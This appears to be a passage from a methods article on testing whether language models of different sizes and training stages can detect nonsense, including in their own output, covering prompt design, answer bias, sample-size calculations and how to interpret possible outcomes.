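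Compression (storing each parameter with fewer bits) may have hidden part of a size effect in de Langis and colleagues' study. Researchers can check this directly with Gemma 4, because Google has published compressed versions of every size. The 31-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes uncompressed and about 19 compressed. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that compression changed their correlation dimension measure by less than 3 percent on average, but it could still make a model's stated judgments worse.

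All wordings of the question should be about the same property. In one of their three instructions, de Langis and colleagues told models to rate a story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence, which mixes two properties. In the study of refusals, changes to the system prompt affected response bias more than discrimination, but prompt changes can affect discrimination too. When Laubrock moved the question from after the text to before it, the measured effect of post-training changed by an average of 0.30 in individual comparisons, not much less than the effect's average size of 0.43.

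Reversing the question helps control for a model's preference for one answer word. The experimenter asks "Is this passage nonsense?" in half of the trials and "Does this passage make sense?" in the other half. A model that prefers to answer "no" will flag nonsense less readily when asked the first question and more readily when asked the second. Dong and colleagues found that such a preference explained most of the apparent caution of three Qwen3.5 models.

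Context length limits which models a test can include. OLMo 2 7B has a context window of only 4,096 tokens, so it can't be tested on contradictions spread over a long story. Tests of those contradictions would need newer model families.

To check that a small model understands the task, the experimenter can use the same two-answer format to ask whether each passage mentions food. If the model does well on food and badly on nonsense, the format isn't the problem. Laubrock also excluded from the statistical comparisons cases where a model gave less than 30 percent of its probability to the two permitted answers. The experimenter can also add labelled examples to the prompt. Sixteen examples improved the authorship judgments in 8 of 11 cases on chat messages, while two examples hardly helped. If examples close the gap between a small and a large model on nonsense, the small model could already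 tell the passages apart and had only misunderstood what counts as nonsense.

The sound passages also serve as the comparison for restart phrases. A model that writes "Wait, I made a mistake" in 30 percent of broken passages and 28 percent of sound ones has learned to use the phrase whether or not something is wrong. If the rate in sound passages were only 2 percent, that would suggest the model responds to the fault.

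### How many passages and how many models

The number of passages depends on which effect the experimenter wants to find. Suppose two models each flag 70 percent of nonsense and 30 percent of sound text, and there are $n$ passages of each type from each writer. If the judgments are independent, the standard error of $S$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.105}{n}}$$

The same formula applies to the gap between the two judges, averaged over both writers' text. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting a 15-point gap between judges therefore takes 37 nonsense and 37 sound passages from each writer, while detecting a 3-point advantage on a model's own text takes about 915 of each. The numbers required in practice should be somewhat lower, because judges tend to find the same passages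 difficult and the comparison removes that shared variation.

Testing for self-recognition on just one kind of nonsense would take about 11,000 labels, if three readers each labelled 915 passages of each type from each of two writers. Collecting loops would also be slow, because at QwQ-32B's looping rate on contest mathematics, it would take almost 23,000 answers to get 915 of them. A practical plan would start by comparing judges on the same text, and test for self-recognition only on the kinds of nonsense that are easy to collect.

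Testing more passages can't make up for testing too few model families. A thousand passages may show precisely that OLMo 2 32B does better than OLMo 2 7B, but not whether larger models do better in general. Laubrock therefore averaged the results within each of six families and treated each family as one observation. With five families, the average effect has to be at least 1.24 times the standard deviation between families to reach significance, so the test could easily miss an effect that varied a lot from one family to the next.

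Training runs also vary by chance. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The ten models of each size differ only in the random numbers used in training. An experimenter could measure surprisal and probe accuracy in all of them. If models of the same size differ as much as models of different sizes, a gap between one small and one large model is weak evidence that size matters. A strict test of privileged access also needs near-copies of each model, and these sets provide nine.

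### Which results would support which conclusion

The clearest evidence would come from having models of two sizes judge the same passages, each before and after post-training. The table shows invented values of $d'$ for four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Small, pretrained | Small, post-trained | Large, pretrained | Large, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size helps | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
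| Training helps | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Training helps only the large model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| No difference | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A study that tested only finished assistants could not distinguish the first outcome from the third, because both would give 0.5 against 1.3. In the first outcome, size limits a small model, whereas in the third, a large model gains nothing from its size until it has the right training, and a different training method might work for small models too.

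The claim that size helps would also have to hold in most of the model families, for each kind of nonsense separately, and after controlling for wording and format. The four measurements may still give different results. If probes improve with size but stated judgments do not, larger models encode the fault more clearly without reporting it any better. If stated judgments improve but recovery does not, larger models are better at judging broken text but no more likely to stop writing it.

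If larger models were better at recognising nonsense in all text, but models had no advantage on their own text, that would mean larger models are simply better readers. Size would specifically improve a model's ability to recognise its own nonsense only if the advantage on its own text grew with size, and did so in sensitivity ($d'$) rather than only in response bias.

A claim of "no difference" also needs evidence, since a small study can miss a real gap. Before starting, the experimenter should decide on the smallest difference that would matter, for example 0.2 in $d'$. An equivalence test then supports "no difference" only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Dong and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether retraining four models had changed their discrimination. None of the four showed a significant change, but the test could rule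 out a change of more than 0.12 on their scale for only two. The data for the other two were too imprecise to decide.
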